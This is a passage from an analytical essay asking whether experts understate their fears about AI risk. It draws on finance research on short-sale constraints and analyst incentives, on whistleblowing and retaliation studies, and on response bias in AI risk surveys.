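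Doukas and colleagues, whose own tests went against Miller, used 35,782 yearly observations of US companies from 1983 to 2001. When they ranked companies by the spread of analysts' forecasts, as Diether and colleagues had, the disputed shares again did worse, but by only about 4.9 percentage points a year. They think the gap was smaller because they sorted the companies once a year instead of every month and used more detailed forecast data.

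They then argued that the spread of forecasts is a poor measure of disagreement. In the formula they use, it is

spread = *V* × (1 − *ρ*)

where *V* is uncertainty, meaning how far wrong analysts are likely to be, and *ρ* (rho) is how closely their errors resemble one another. Take two companies with a spread of 1. At one, *V* is 10 and *ρ* is 0.9, so the analysts know very little and mostly make the same mistakes. At the other, *V* is 2 and *ρ* is 0.5, so they know much more but see the company differently. Only the second has much real disagreement.

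Ranking companies by 1 − *ρ* reversed the result. Shares with the most disagreement returned 1.44% a month and those with the least returned 0.35%. Shares with more disagreement had higher returns whether the company was large or small, and whether its shares were easy or hard to short. Doukas and colleagues concluded that investors see disagreement as a risk and pay less for shares with more of it.

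However, nobody can calculate *ρ* until a company reports its earnings, which happens during the year whose returns the test measures. Analysts' forecasts in the sample were too high on average, so where all the analysts made the same mistake, the company had usually earned less than they forecast and its shares had probably fallen. That alone could produce low returns in the group with the least disagreement. Doukas and colleagues used *ρ* because no equivalent was available in advance. Their result held when they left out the months around earnings announcements, which makes this explanation less likely, but bad news can leak out earlier.

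Their data also contain some evidence that short selling matters. The fifth of shares with the most short selling returned 0.33% a month, against 1.72% for the fifth with the least. Perhaps the heavily shorted shares were overpriced because borrowing them had become expensive. But heavy short selling means that many pessimists did manage to trade, and they may have been right about the companies.

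### When regulators changed the rules

Hard-to-short companies tend to be small and have few large institutional owners, so they might do badly for other reasons. A 2005 rule change allows a cleaner comparison. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) suspended a restriction on short selling for about 1,000 companies, choosing every third name from lists ranked by trading volume. The restriction had, roughly, stopped traders from selling short while a price was falling. Diether, Lee and Werner (2009) found in *It's SHO Time!* that short selling in these shares increased but daily returns didn't change. If the restriction had kept out enough pessimists to inflate prices, prices should have dropped when it was suspended.

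The rule was mild, though, because a determined pessimist could get round it by waiting for the price to tick up. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about obstacles that pessimists can't avoid.

In September 2008, the week the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the SEC banned most short selling in nearly 1,000 financial stocks for about three weeks. Boehmer, Jones and Zhang (2013), in *Shackling Short Sellers*, found that short selling in the larger companies fell by about 77% and that trading in them became much more expensive. Prices jumped when the ban began, as Miller would have predicted. But the US government was announcing a rescue of the banks at the same time, and companies added to the ban later got no similar jump, so the rescue is the more likely cause.

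Other countries imposed bans at different times and on different sets of shares, which makes it easier to separate the bans' effects from those of any single event. *Short-Selling Bans Around the World* (Beber and Pagano, 2013) compared 30 countries. The bans made shares harder to trade and prices slower to reflect news, especially in falling markets. They did not hold prices up, except possibly those of US financial stocks. These results seem to fit Diamond and Verrecchia's model, in which a ban delays the effect of bad news on prices without making them too high on average, better than Miller's.

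The bans on short selling are also imperfect evidence, because they restricted only pessimists who didn't already own the shares. Owners could still sell, and in the panic of 2008 many of them were pessimists. A ban in a calm market, where most owners are optimistic about their shares, might have raised prices more.

### What is left of Miller's prediction

Daniel and colleagues, in their 2023 review, say the evidence "overwhelmingly" supports Miller. Besides studies like those above, they point to newly listed companies, whose shares are hard to borrow at first and tend to do badly over the following years, and to laboratory markets, where prices fall when the experimenter relaxes the limits on short selling. Their verdict deserves somewhat less weight because they build on Miller's model in their own work and deliberately leave out theories in which disagreement can't cause overpricing.

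Driskill later retested the link between widely spread forecasts and poor returns, looking at returns around earnings announcements. Driskill finds that the link comes from uncertainty, as Doukas and colleagues had argued, but also finds a robust effect of the kind Miller predicted among the companies most likely to be hard to short, which made up 3.5% of the sample. Driskill thinks Miller and his opponents can both be right, with Miller right about a limited number of companies.

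The number of stocks that are costly to borrow may be growing. According to Daniel and colleagues, about 9% of US stocks cost more than 1% a year to borrow in 2000 and 2001, and almost 50% did in 2023. A 1% fee will hardly deter an investor who expects a share to lose a fifth of its value within a year. But the average fee for the smallest companies rose from about 2.5% in 2010 to over 30% in 2023, which would deter that investor.

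Some of the cost of betting against a share may be deliberate. In Daniel and colleagues' model, a lender who controls the supply of a share can earn more by holding some of it back, which raises both the borrowing fee and the share price. In 2017 pension funds and other investors sued several large banks, accusing them of blocking new lending platforms to keep fees high. By August 2023 some of the banks had settled for a combined $580 million. An employer that writes a non-disparagement clause also deliberately penalizes pessimism, though to keep people quiet rather than to earn fees.

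This evidence most plausibly means that obstacles to betting against a stock inflate its price when they keep out nearly all the pessimists, and have little visible effect when they are only a nuisance. But a deterrent too small to affect a share price could still bias an AI survey, where an academic who gives a high estimate risks mild embarrassment at most. A single rich pessimist who gets past the obstacles in a market can sell a million shares and move the price by herself, while a pessimist who takes a survey gets only one answer and can't make up for the colleagues who stayed away.

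Allowing pessimists to trade also doesn't guarantee a correct price. Daniel and colleagues find that short sellers, too, seem to lose money over periods longer than most studies examine.

### Analysts who are paid to have opinions

Stock analysts resemble AI experts more closely than traders do, because they state their opinions under their own names. Most work for brokerages and forecast the earnings of companies they follow. These brokerages often want those companies as banking clients, and they earn commissions when customers buy shares, so they have reasons to prefer optimistic forecasts.

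Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, looked for this preference in analysts' careers. Their data covered 12,336 analysts at 619 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000. They couldn't see salaries, so they recorded who moved into or out of the ten most prestigious houses, where pay could exceed $15 million a year. They counted an analyst as optimistic if her forecasts over three years were usually higher than the average of other analysts' forecasts for the same companies. (Optimism here is about a company's profits, not about AI.)

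In a typical year, 2.73% of experienced analysts at ordinary brokerage houses moved up to a top house, and 7.77% of those at top houses moved down. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each kind of analyst's chances of moving up or down and those of other analysts. Hong and Kubik controlled for accuracy when they estimated the effect of optimism.

| Analysts | Chance of moving up | Chance of moving down |
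|---|---|---|
| Most optimistic tenth | +2.5 | −3.2 |
| Least optimistic tenth | −0.3 (not significant) | +0.4 (not significant) |
| Most accurate tenth | +1.1 | −2.5 (not significant) |
| Least accurate tenth | −1.4 | +4.8 |

Being very optimistic nearly doubled an analyst's chance of moving up to a top brokerage house. Over five years, a very optimistic analyst would have roughly a 24% chance of moving up, compared with 13% for an average analyst. This estimate is only just statistically significant by the usual test, so the true effect could be much smaller. There is stronger evidence that optimism protected analysts at top houses from moving to a less prestigious one.

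The second row matters most for whether analysts keep pessimism to themselves. The least optimistic analysts did about as well as everyone else, so brokerage houses seem to have rewarded optimism more than they punished pessimism. An analyst who wants a promotion still gives something up by being pessimistic, so the incentives are still uneven, but they push the most ambitious analysts towards optimism rather than making every analyst afraid to be pessimistic.

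The study may understate the punishment for pessimism, because Hong and Kubik couldn't track analysts who left the profession. They also needed three years of forecasts to score an analyst, so a pessimist fired in her second year wouldn't appear in their results. Earlier work by Hong, Kubik and Solomon found that young analysts were more likely than older ones to leave the profession after making bold forecasts. That suggests newcomers also run a risk when their forecasts are far from the consensus in either direction.

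Analysts had a stronger incentive to be optimistic when their house had more at stake. If an analyst's house had recently brought a company to the stock market, her mistakes about that company hurt her career less and her optimism helped it more. Accuracy also mattered less during the internet boom of the late 1990s, and optimism probably mattered more. In the best-known case from those years, Merrill Lynch replaced Jonathan Cohen with Henry Blodget. Cohen relied on valuation models and couldn't accept the figures that internet companies gave him, while Blodget was happy to follow them. Even after the shares Blodget had championed collapsed, Merrill Lynch gave him one of the most sought-after assignments, covering Microsoft.

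None of this proves that analysts wrote forecasts they didn't believe. If brokerage houses promote sincere optimists, the top houses will fill up with optimists even if no one misstates their views. In an earlier survey, about 30 investment professionals thought that conflicts of interest explained analysts' optimism better than honest error or selection did, but the impressions of so few people don't settle the question.

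Analysts have reason to please company managers as well as their own employers. Ke and Yu (2006) conclude that analysts bias their forecasts to win managers' favour and get better access to private information. They found this pattern whether or not the analyst's employer had an investment bank. Outside evaluators of AI models are in a similar position because they need a company's permission to examine its internal records. Even if nobody threatens her, an evaluator might soften a report to make sure she is invited to the next review.

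### Analysts who stop talking

An analyst who thinks badly of a company can stop covering it instead of saying so. McNichols and O'Brien (1997), in *Self-selection and analyst coverage*, found that analysts tend to add companies they view favourably and drop those they don't. According to a summary from Stanford University, return on equity (profit relative to the shareholders' money in the business) was highest for companies analysts had just added, followed by those they already covered, those they dropped, and those no analyst in the sample covered. As a result, an analyst's last published forecast for a company seldom includes the bad news that made her drop it.

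An invented example shows how this changes the figure investors see. Nine analysts expect a company to earn 60 cents a share, 70 cents, and so on up to $1.40, so their median forecast is $1.00. When the three most pessimistic analysts stop covering the company, the median rises to $1.15, even though the remaining six are sincere and nobody has changed their mind.

Investors can correct for this because they know who used to cover the company. If they assume that all three missing analysts would have given forecasts below the lowest remaining one, they can add three blanks at the bottom of the list and take the fifth of the nine entries as the median, which is $1.00 again. They don't need to know how pessimistic the three were, but they do need to know why each one left. If one of them had only changed jobs, the right list would have eight names and a median of $1.05, so the corrected figure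 of $1.00 would be too low.

*Suppressed Negative Information and Future Underperformance* (Scherbina, 2008) tested whether real investors make this kind of allowance. Scherbina, who had also worked on the 2002 study of disagreement, used the proportion of analysts who had stopped revising their forecasts of a company's annual earnings to estimate how much bad news analysts were withholding. When that proportion was high, the company's earnings were more likely to fall short of expectations, and its share price tended to drop when it announced them. So the analysts' silence was a sign of bad news, and investors had not fully allowed for it. Scherbina calculated that a trader could have profited from the pattern.

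Institutions such as pension funds did notice, and tended to sell as more analysts fell silent. This bears on the view that readers can discount for silence, because these professional investors corrected only part of the overpricing, even with a complete list of past forecasts and a direct financial reason to study it. Readers of an AI survey have no such list, though the Forecasting Research Institute could make a similar adjustment if its panel lost its most pessimistic members halfway through the year.

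### What earnings do that AI forecasts lack

Analysts' careers also depended on accuracy, as the last two rows of the table show. The least accurate tenth were far more likely to lose a place at a top brokerage house. Companies publish their earnings, so an analyst who inflated every forecast would soon look foolish, and this limits how much analysts can gain from optimism. Forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 can't be checked against yearly results. If AI companies did favour calm staff, or safety organisations alarmed staff, neither group would face a similar penalty for going too far.

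Published results also reveal bad news that nobody wanted to volunteer. *The Difference in the Informativeness of Positive and Negative Stock Returns* (2020) finds that good news about companies reaches the market all the time, while bad news arrives mostly on days when companies make disclosures. System cards and published incidents are partial equivalents for AI. They can correct an opinion about a particular model, but they can't show whether 5% or 25% was the better estimate of the chance of human extinction this century.

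Economists rely on the same correction to detect overpricing. Diether and colleagues' only evidence that disputed shares had been too expensive was that the shares did badly afterwards. A researcher repeating the study on AI risk could rank questions by how much experts disagreed, but would have no outcomes to compare the answers with. Forecasts about AI's capabilities over the next year or two can soon be checked, so they can show which experts are well informed. They are much weaker evidence of whether those experts understate their fear of disaster, because someone could predict next year's test scores perfectly and still publish half her real estimate of the chance of extinction.

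### Bets that nobody can collect

A market could reveal unspoken pessimism about most AI risks, because pessimists could trade anonymously and make money if they were right. It can't reward a correct bet on human extinction, because no one would be alive to pay or collect the winnings.

Suppose a prediction market sells a contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out by 2100. Someone who puts the chance at 20% would normally pay up to 20 cents for a $1 contract, but this one is worth nothing to her because it pays only if she is dead. The price will therefore stay near zero whether traders think the chance is 1% or 50%. Like a short-sale constraint, this keeps pessimism out of the price, but no regulator could lift it because it comes from the event itself.

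Selling the opposite contract, which pays $1 if humanity survives, doesn't help. Our pessimist would lose her money only if everyone died, and then she would have no use for it. So although the usual reasoning says she should value the contract at 80 cents, ignoring interest, she has as much reason to pay nearly a dollar as someone who is certain that humanity will survive, apart from what she could have spent the money on in the meantime. Pessimists merely stay out of Miller's market, but they might push the price of this contract in the optimists' direction.

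A bet can avoid this problem by paying the pessimist first, so that he can use the money before the disaster he predicts. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030.

The bet is in effect a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, so it is hard to infer a probability from its terms. A pessimist who can borrow from a bank at 3% above inflation has no reason to borrow from an optimist at 5.5%, since she wouldn't have to repay either loan if the world ended. If she can't borrow elsewhere, she might accept Caplan's terms for the cash, whatever she thinks of AI. The optimist also has to trust her to repay the money 13 years later, which is easier if she is a well-known writer than if she is an anonymous engineer.

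Bets on smaller disasters avoid the worst of this problem. If AI caused an accident that killed a million people, courts and banks would still exist, and winners could still be paid. A market could therefore price that risk, at least over a few years. An engineer could bet on it without telling her employer, provided her employment contract and the law let her trade on what she knew.

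## What whistleblowing in other industries shows

Only a handful of AI employees have publicly criticised their own companies, and the companies usually disagree with them about what happened next. In other industries, thousands of employees have become whistleblowers, meaning they reported wrongdoing at work to someone who could act on it. Economists have studied what made them speak up and what happened to them afterwards.

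### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, dropped those that looked frivolous, and searched the news coverage of each remaining case, about 800 articles on average, to find who first brought the fraud to light. They credit the exposure of Enron, for example, to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than to Sherron Watkins, the employee the media called the whistleblower.

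In 152 of the cases, someone other than the company's management exposed the fraud. Employees exposed 17% of these, more than any other group. Short sellers exposed 14.5%, and journalists and industry regulators 13% each. But employees had the best access to the facts. Dyck and colleagues think that few frauds, if any, can happen without several employees knowing, so in most cases some of them probably knew and said nothing, unless they secretly tipped off a journalist.

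Ten of the 27 employees who exposed a fraud hid their identity. Of the 17 whose names became public, 82% said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Several moved to another industry or town to escape harassment, and many told reporters they wouldn't do it again.

Journalists who exposed frauds did much better. None were demoted within a year, compared with 12% of similar journalists at the same publications, and 18% were promoted, compared with 10%. But half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost the client, compared with about 15% of auditors whose clients' frauds came out some other way. News of fraud is profitable for a newspaper but not for the auditor's client. How much an AI researcher suffers for voicing pessimism could likewise depend on whether she works for a company or for an organisation that campaigns against it.

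Money can offset what whistleblowers lose. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Three employees in the sample received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, but only 14% in other industries. The gap remained when Dyck and colleagues controlled for regulation and the number of management layers. Health care could still differ in other ways. For example, doctors and nurses may feel a stronger professional duty to report fraud.

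Court rulings provide a cleaner test. In *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied more than 5,000 lawsuits under the False Claims Act. Three appeals courts had issued rulings at different times that made whistleblowing more lucrative in some parts of the country. Courts in those areas then received 6.9% more lawsuits than they otherwise would have. The government investigated the average case for longer and a slightly larger share ended in a settlement, so the extra lawsuits were probably not mostly baseless. The effect is much smaller than the gap between health care and other industries, but the rulings only improved an existing reward, while most employees outside health care had no prospect of one.

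Rewards can also become too large. Collier's *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes research which concludes that as rewards grow, employees eventually report less because they no longer receive the information they need to do so.

### Shares as a reason to keep quiet

A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. An option to buy at $90 is worth at least $10 when the share trades at $100, but using it would lose money if the share fell to $80. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, share prices fell by about 20% on average in the two days around a fraud's exposure, so an employee with options had a lot to lose by exposing one.

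Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) asked whether stock options keep ordinary staff quiet in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*. They examined 784 shareholder lawsuits over financial misreporting, filed against 663 companies from 1996 to 2011. According to Posner (2016), who summarised the results for a law firm's blog, companies granted ordinary staff options over an average of 2.49% of their shares while they were misreporting, compared with 1.62% at similar companies. After the misreporting became public, the figure fell to 1.67%.

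Among the companies that misreported, those without a whistleblower had granted options over 2.44% of their shares, and those with one had granted 1.37%. This fits the idea that options discourage whistleblowing. But companies didn't grant options at random, and one with unusually loyal staff might both share more of its profits with them and have fewer whistleblowers. Call and colleagues describe their evidence as "circumstantial" because they couldn't observe why anyone spoke or stayed silent. The sample also contains only companies that somebody sued. It leaves out any company where options kept the misreporting from coming out, so the study could understate the effect.

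Even if stock options keep employees quiet about fraud, they may do less to suppress opinions about AI, because an engineer's survey answer won't move her company's share price. The comparison with fraud fits better if she has evidence that the company lied to customers about a safety test.

### When speaking costs less

Higher unemployment benefits make retaliation less harmful to employees who lose their jobs, without changing what employees know. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that large increases in benefits led employees to file more workplace safety complaints with the regulator, which also found more violations and imposed more penalties. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations. This is good evidence that fear of dismissal had kept employees from reporting real problems.

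The study identifies only the employees whom better benefits persuaded to complain. Others may have been too frightened to complain at any plausible level of benefits, and the study can't show how many. It also doesn't show how much an increase in benefits would matter to an AI engineer, who earns far more than any benefit would pay but can probably find another job easily.

Dahl and Knepper (2022), in *The Value of Outside Options Amid the Threat of Retaliation*, found a similar pattern in the quality of sexual harassment complaints. If victims become more afraid of dismissal, those with weaker evidence should be the first to stop complaining, leaving fewer but stronger complaints. Complaints did become stronger on average when unemployment rose and after a sharp cut in unemployment benefits. During the recession that began in 2007, anonymous Google searches about workplace harassment also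 rose relative to formal complaints. People may search for other reasons, but both results suggest that fear of dismissal deters victims from complaining.

Some people stay silent not out of fear but because they doubt that anybody will act or don't know whom to tell. The US workplace safety regulator issues press releases about companies whose fines exceed a threshold. In *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Leonelli (2025) compared areas where a company's fine led to a press release with areas in the same state where the fine was too small for one. After a press release, complaints about nearby workplaces in the same industry rose by about 15%, though the effect faded after roughly six months. The increase was concentrated in states with high union membership, where workers probably have less reason to fear retaliation. Information therefore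 seems to prompt complaints mainly from workers who already feel fairly safe.

Public sympathy can also make people more willing to speak up. *Minority Whistleblowers* (Sussek, 2023) found that during Pride Month, safety complaints rose in US counties that didn't explicitly protect LGBTQ+ employees from discrimination, relative to counties that did. Employers rarely install or remove safety equipment for a single month, so the hazards probably hadn't changed. In a separate experiment, LGBTQ+ employees surveyed during Pride Month were more willing to report misconduct and less worried about retaliation and their reputations. An employee at an AI company might similarly find it easier to voice pessimism after prominent scientists have done so, even if her contract stays the same.

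### Who is missing from the data

The 82% retaliation figure comes from 17 people who became known because they exposed large frauds. Such a sample leaves out employees whose managers thanked them and corrected the accounts, as well as employees who saw a fraud and kept quiet.

Surveys of ordinary employees can reach both, though their answers are self-reported. The American Accounting Association cites research in which as many as half of the employees who witnessed misconduct chose not to disclose it. Heese and Leonelli cite a 2017 survey by the Ethics and Compliance Institute in which 44% of those who reported misconduct experienced retaliation, which included ostracism and verbal abuse as well as more serious harm. The retaliation rate is much higher among people who sued or made the news.

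| Employees | Share who said they suffered retaliation |
|---|---|
| Survey respondents who had reported misconduct | 44% |
| Whistleblowers who sued under the False Claims Act | 79% |
| Named employees who exposed large frauds | 82% |

The offences differ, and exposing a huge fraud may provoke a harsher response than reporting a false expense claim. But selection alone could produce the gap. Suppose 50 employees report misconduct and 44% of them, or 22, suffer retaliation. Half of those 22 end up in court or in the newspapers, because they have lost their jobs and want compensation, but only one in ten of the other 28 does. Researchers who relied on those sources would find about 14 whistleblowers, of whom 11, or roughly 80%, had suffered retaliation.

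Dyck and colleagues point out a bias in the opposite direction. People who expect the worst consequences are the most likely to stay silent, so those who speak may have had less to fear than the average employee. Their experience would then understate what the others would have faced if they had spoken. Nobody knows which bias is larger, and collecting more cases of the same kind would not correct either one.

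Studies that start from official complaints have a similar weakness. Sussek notes that most earlier researchers, including Call and colleagues and Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, used only cases that had led to an inspection, enforcement or retaliation. Sussek obtained every complaint made to the safety regulator, so the regulator's choices don't affect the sample, but it still leaves out workers who never complained. Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026), in *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints*, dealt with this by asking retail and food service workers about both violations and complaints.

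Asking whistleblowers what happened to them also doesn't show what would have happened if they had kept quiet, since companies that mistreat whistleblowers may mistreat other staff too. Dey and colleagues therefore matched whistleblowers with coworkers of the same gender and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same company. One, five and ten years after suing, the whistleblowers had incomes 7.3% to 8.6% lower than those coworkers, a difference of up to $6,500 a year. The estimate is rough because they inferred income from the neighbourhoods where people lived. They found no meaningful difference in divorces or legal trouble.

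The average whistleblower could expect a reward of about $140,000, enough to cover a loss of $6,500 a year for more than 20 years. These figures make whistleblowing look far less ruinous than the 17 fraud cases do. But an AI employee who warns about a danger that breaks no law would usually get no reward to offset the loss.

### Reporting a fact and voicing a fear

Fraud is illegal, and someone can prove it happened. An engineer who thinks her company's next model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe may have no broken rule to report and no document that would show whether she is right. This difference affects both what she risks and what she could gain by speaking.

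An AI engineer who voices a gloomy forecast usually risks less than an accountant who reveals false invoices. The accountant may send her boss to prison, whereas an AI company can treat the forecast as a difference of opinion, and its chief executive may have made a similar forecast. The accountant's evidence may also identify her, because only a few people saw the invoices, while anyone in the company could hold the engineer's opinion. I would therefore be wrong to apply a retaliation rate anywhere near 82%, or even 44%, to forecasts given in an anonymous survey.

 

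That holds only if she trusts the promise of anonymity. Heese and Leonelli cite a survey of almost 4,000 employees in which 59% thought their identity would become known even if they reported anonymously.

The engineer also has fewer reasons to speak. Fear of legal liability seems to have motivated about 35% of the named whistleblowers in Dyck and colleagues' sample, because an employee who helps to hide a fraud can be prosecuted. Someone who sincerely calls a dangerous model safe has little to fear from the law. The accountant can also hope that investigators will prove her right within a few years, while the engineer might wait decades. The engineer's 10% estimate could also have been reasonable even if no catastrophe happens.

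The engineer has weaker legal protection than the accountant, though the accountant's protection may not have helped much. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the protections in a 2002 US law on corporate fraud had led more employees to come forward. Heese and Leonelli cite a study of 677 retaliation complaints in which only 2% of rulings favoured the employee. Promises from employers may not help either. The American Accounting Association describes an experiment in which explicit assurances against retaliation had the opposite of their intended effect.

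An employee with a specific warning about her employer's model, who would have to give it under her own name, has weaker reasons to speak than someone who has seen a fraud, but she also faces a milder threat. The weaker reasons probably matter more, so she may be at least as likely to keep quiet. Someone asked for an anonymous opinion about AI in general seems less likely to keep quiet than the fraud witness, because answering takes a few minutes and needs little courage.

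If 50 accountants know about false invoices and one hands them to a regulator, the truth comes out even if the other 49 stay silent. But if 50 engineers are worried about AI risk and only one says so, outsiders learn only that one engineer is worried. An aggregated judgment depends on how many people speak, so even a mild deterrent can distort it.

The engineer can understate a risk, an option the accountant mostly lacks because an invoice is either false or genuine. An engineer who believes the risk is 10% can write 3%, and no one could show that she was insincere. Researchers who count complaints and lawsuits would miss this.

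## What surveys and forecasts of AI risk show

If experts soften their estimates of AI risk in public, they should give higher estimates when nobody can trace their answers. Bensinger's 2021 survey seemed to show this. It went to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. The second of its two questions asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted. *Existential risk from AI survey results* gives a median answer of 30% and a mean of 40%. A reader who had collected published estimates compared these figures with about 15 others and found only about three that were higher.

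### Two anonymous surveys of the same field

Nine months before Bensinger's survey, 75 of 135 researchers answered a similar anonymous one, described in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021). They worked on AI safety or governance, many at the organisations Bensinger later contacted. The published summary left out their overall estimate of the risk, but one of the organisers gave it in the discussion of Bensinger's results. The median chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, was 10%, and the mean was 23%. Both surveys were anonymous, so anonymity can't explain why Bensinger's median was three times as high.

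The scope of the questions should have pushed the results the other way. Clarke and colleagues asked about any existential catastrophe due to AI, including from war and deliberate misuse, and their median respondent assigned only half of the total risk to the three scenarios closest to Bensinger's question. But "existential catastrophe" sounds more extreme than Bensinger's wording, which described a future that falls drastically short of what it could have been, and some people may have taken it to mean extinction alone. Several of Bensinger's respondents said their answers depended on how they read his question. One who answered 50% would have said about 15% on a narrower reading.

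Bensinger let people write any number, while Clarke and colleagues offered a list of percentages starting at 0.0001%. Fourteen of the options were below 10% and only two were above 90%, which Bensinger thought made low answers look normal. His own survey may have made high answers look normal, since he worked at MIRI and had just been arguing on a forum that the risk was high.

Five of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked were at MIRI, and their mean answer to his second question was 80%. In the earlier survey, only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked there. Leaving out those five MIRI employees lowers Bensinger's mean from 40% to 35%, which closes less than a third of the gap between the two surveys' means. The 22 people who named another employer had a mean of 28%, close to the earlier survey's 23%, but their median was still 26%.

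The remaining 17 people named no employer, and their mean answer was 45%. If five or six of them were MIRI staff who answered like their colleagues, that would explain the high figure. Or worried people elsewhere may have preferred not to say where they worked, as one would expect if people are penalized for voicing pessimism. Readers can't tell which, because Bensinger removed respondents' names before publishing the answers. He therefore knew who at least some of the respondents were, though the public did not.

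Two anonymous surveys of overlapping groups can therefore have medians 20 points apart for reasons that may have nothing to do with fear of speaking openly, so the gap between Bensinger's results and the signed estimates is poor evidence that people were holding back in public.

Bensinger's results also undercut the private impression on which he had largely based his belief in hidden pessimism. In 2017 he had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five organisations would put the chance of a permanent and drastic loss because of unsolved technical safety problems above 10%. Of the 19 respondents who fitted this description, 11 (58%) gave more than 10% on the closest question. He thought opinion in the field had shifted since 2017, which may partly explain the lower figure, but he also accepted that the result cast doubt on his original claim.

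Some people feel pressure even in an anonymous survey. One respondent to the 2020 survey recalled feeling uneasy about answering 65% when they expected well-regarded colleagues to say 10%, because the answer might make the respondent or their community look weird. They still gave their real estimate.

### How much silence the researcher survey could hide

The 2023 survey of published AI researchers reached a much broader group. Grace and colleagues asked nearly all respondents to imagine machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median probability for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, and 37.8% of respondents gave that outcome at least 10%.

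If half of all researchers put the chance at 10% or more, the true median would be at least 10%, twice the published figure. The formula for apparent odds shows what difference in speaking rates would turn an even split into 37.8%:

*a* / *b* = 0.378 / 0.622 = 0.61

So the more worried researchers need only have replied at 61% of the others' rate. The same test works in the other direction. In the published results, 57.8% of respondents gave 5% or more. If people in that group were 1.37 times as likely to reply as the rest, they make up only half of the field, and any bigger difference would put the true median below 5%. As about 15% of all those contacted replied, the ratios correspond to these response rates:

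| True median | Dividing line | Response rate at or above the line | Response rate below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | An estimate of 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Just under 5% | An estimate of 5% | 17% | 13% |

Neither pair of rates looks implausible. The second requires a smaller difference, so it is somewhat easier to attribute the published median to pessimists who were eager to respond than to pessimists who stayed silent.

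The true median could also be 10% if some respondents understated their estimates. If the people who replied were typical of the field, this would require about one in five of those who answered below 10% to have privately believed 10% or more.

Grace and colleagues used public information to compare 369 people who replied with 589 who didn't. People working in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average person contacted, women 66% as likely, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations 69% as likely. (The 61% matches the figure in the sensitivity test only by coincidence.) Response rates therefore vary enough between groups of researchers to produce an error of the size in the table.

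Differences in response rates distort the result only if the groups hold different opinions, and most of these groups didn't differ much. Industry and academic researchers both gave a median of 5% for the chance of human extinction. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10%, and people in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as average, which suggests that the survey slightly understated researchers' concern. The comparison can't show whether, among people of the same sex, country and type of employer, those who were more worried replied less often.

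The survey's vague invitation is better evidence that fear did not keep people from responding, though the organisers' names and links to earlier surveys hinted at the topic. In 2022, AI Impacts tried sending invitations under different logos, including MIRI's, and response rates were 8% to 9% with each. The similar rates are reassuring but not conclusive, because a MIRI logo could have attracted some pessimists and put off as many optimists without changing the total.

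A few people do refuse to take part because of their opinions. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts gave people who declined a link to explain why. Only 12 used it, out of tens of thousands, and two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as campaigns to slow AI down. AI Impacts thinks it unlikely that as many as 10% of non-respondents stay away for such reasons. Even if 10% did in 2023, and all of them put the risk below 5%, the share of researchers who put it at 5% or more would fall only from 57.8% to about 53%, and the median would still be 5%.

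AI Impacts also points to respondents who had thought very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have joined the survey out of concern about AI, yet their median probability for extinction or something similar was also 5%. This makes it hard to argue that committed pessimists produced the headline figure, but it doesn't show whether other pessimists chose not to take part.

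People who had thought about the subject a lot gave a median of 9%. The difference looks much larger in the survey's 2024 preprint, where one table shows 71% of this group putting more than 10% on an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. The 71% looks like a mistake, because another table gives the group's median for that outcome as 5%. Two figures were probably swapped, which would make the correct one 41%, in line with the rest of the results. Researchers who have thought more about the subject are therefore a little more worried, though Grace and colleagues note that worry may be what made them think about it.

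The wording of a question can move the median as much as silence does in the sensitivity test. Grace and colleagues asked one random group how likely "future AI advances" were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median was 5%. They asked another random group how likely humans' inability to control AI was to cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. The second median should have been lower, because inability to control AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause that outcome.

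Karger and colleagues found a far bigger effect in a 2023 study that Grace and colleagues discuss. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower when the question included the odds of rare events, such as being killed by lightning. AI Impacts replies that nobody else has yet observed such an effect, and researchers used to working with numbers may be less suggestible. But if it affects them even slightly, a published estimate of 5% partly reflects how the organisers asked the question.

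### When worrying became respectable

The survey's 2022 and 2023 rounds allow another test, because worrying about AI in public became much easier between them. ChatGPT appeared, and prominent researchers and executives signed two widely publicised letters about AI's dangers. Respondents' risk estimates should have risen if stigma had been holding them down, or if pessimism had become advantageous and respondents were exaggerating to match.

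The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38% between the two surveys, and the mean probability fell from 14% to 9%. The median answers to the two questions about human extinction asked in both years stayed at 5% and 10%.

The simplest explanation is that researchers weren't hiding much in an anonymised survey to begin with. Alternatively, respondents could have become franker and less worried at the same time, with the two changes cancelling out. The organisers had also expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, though respondents from the original two gave answers very similar to everyone else's.

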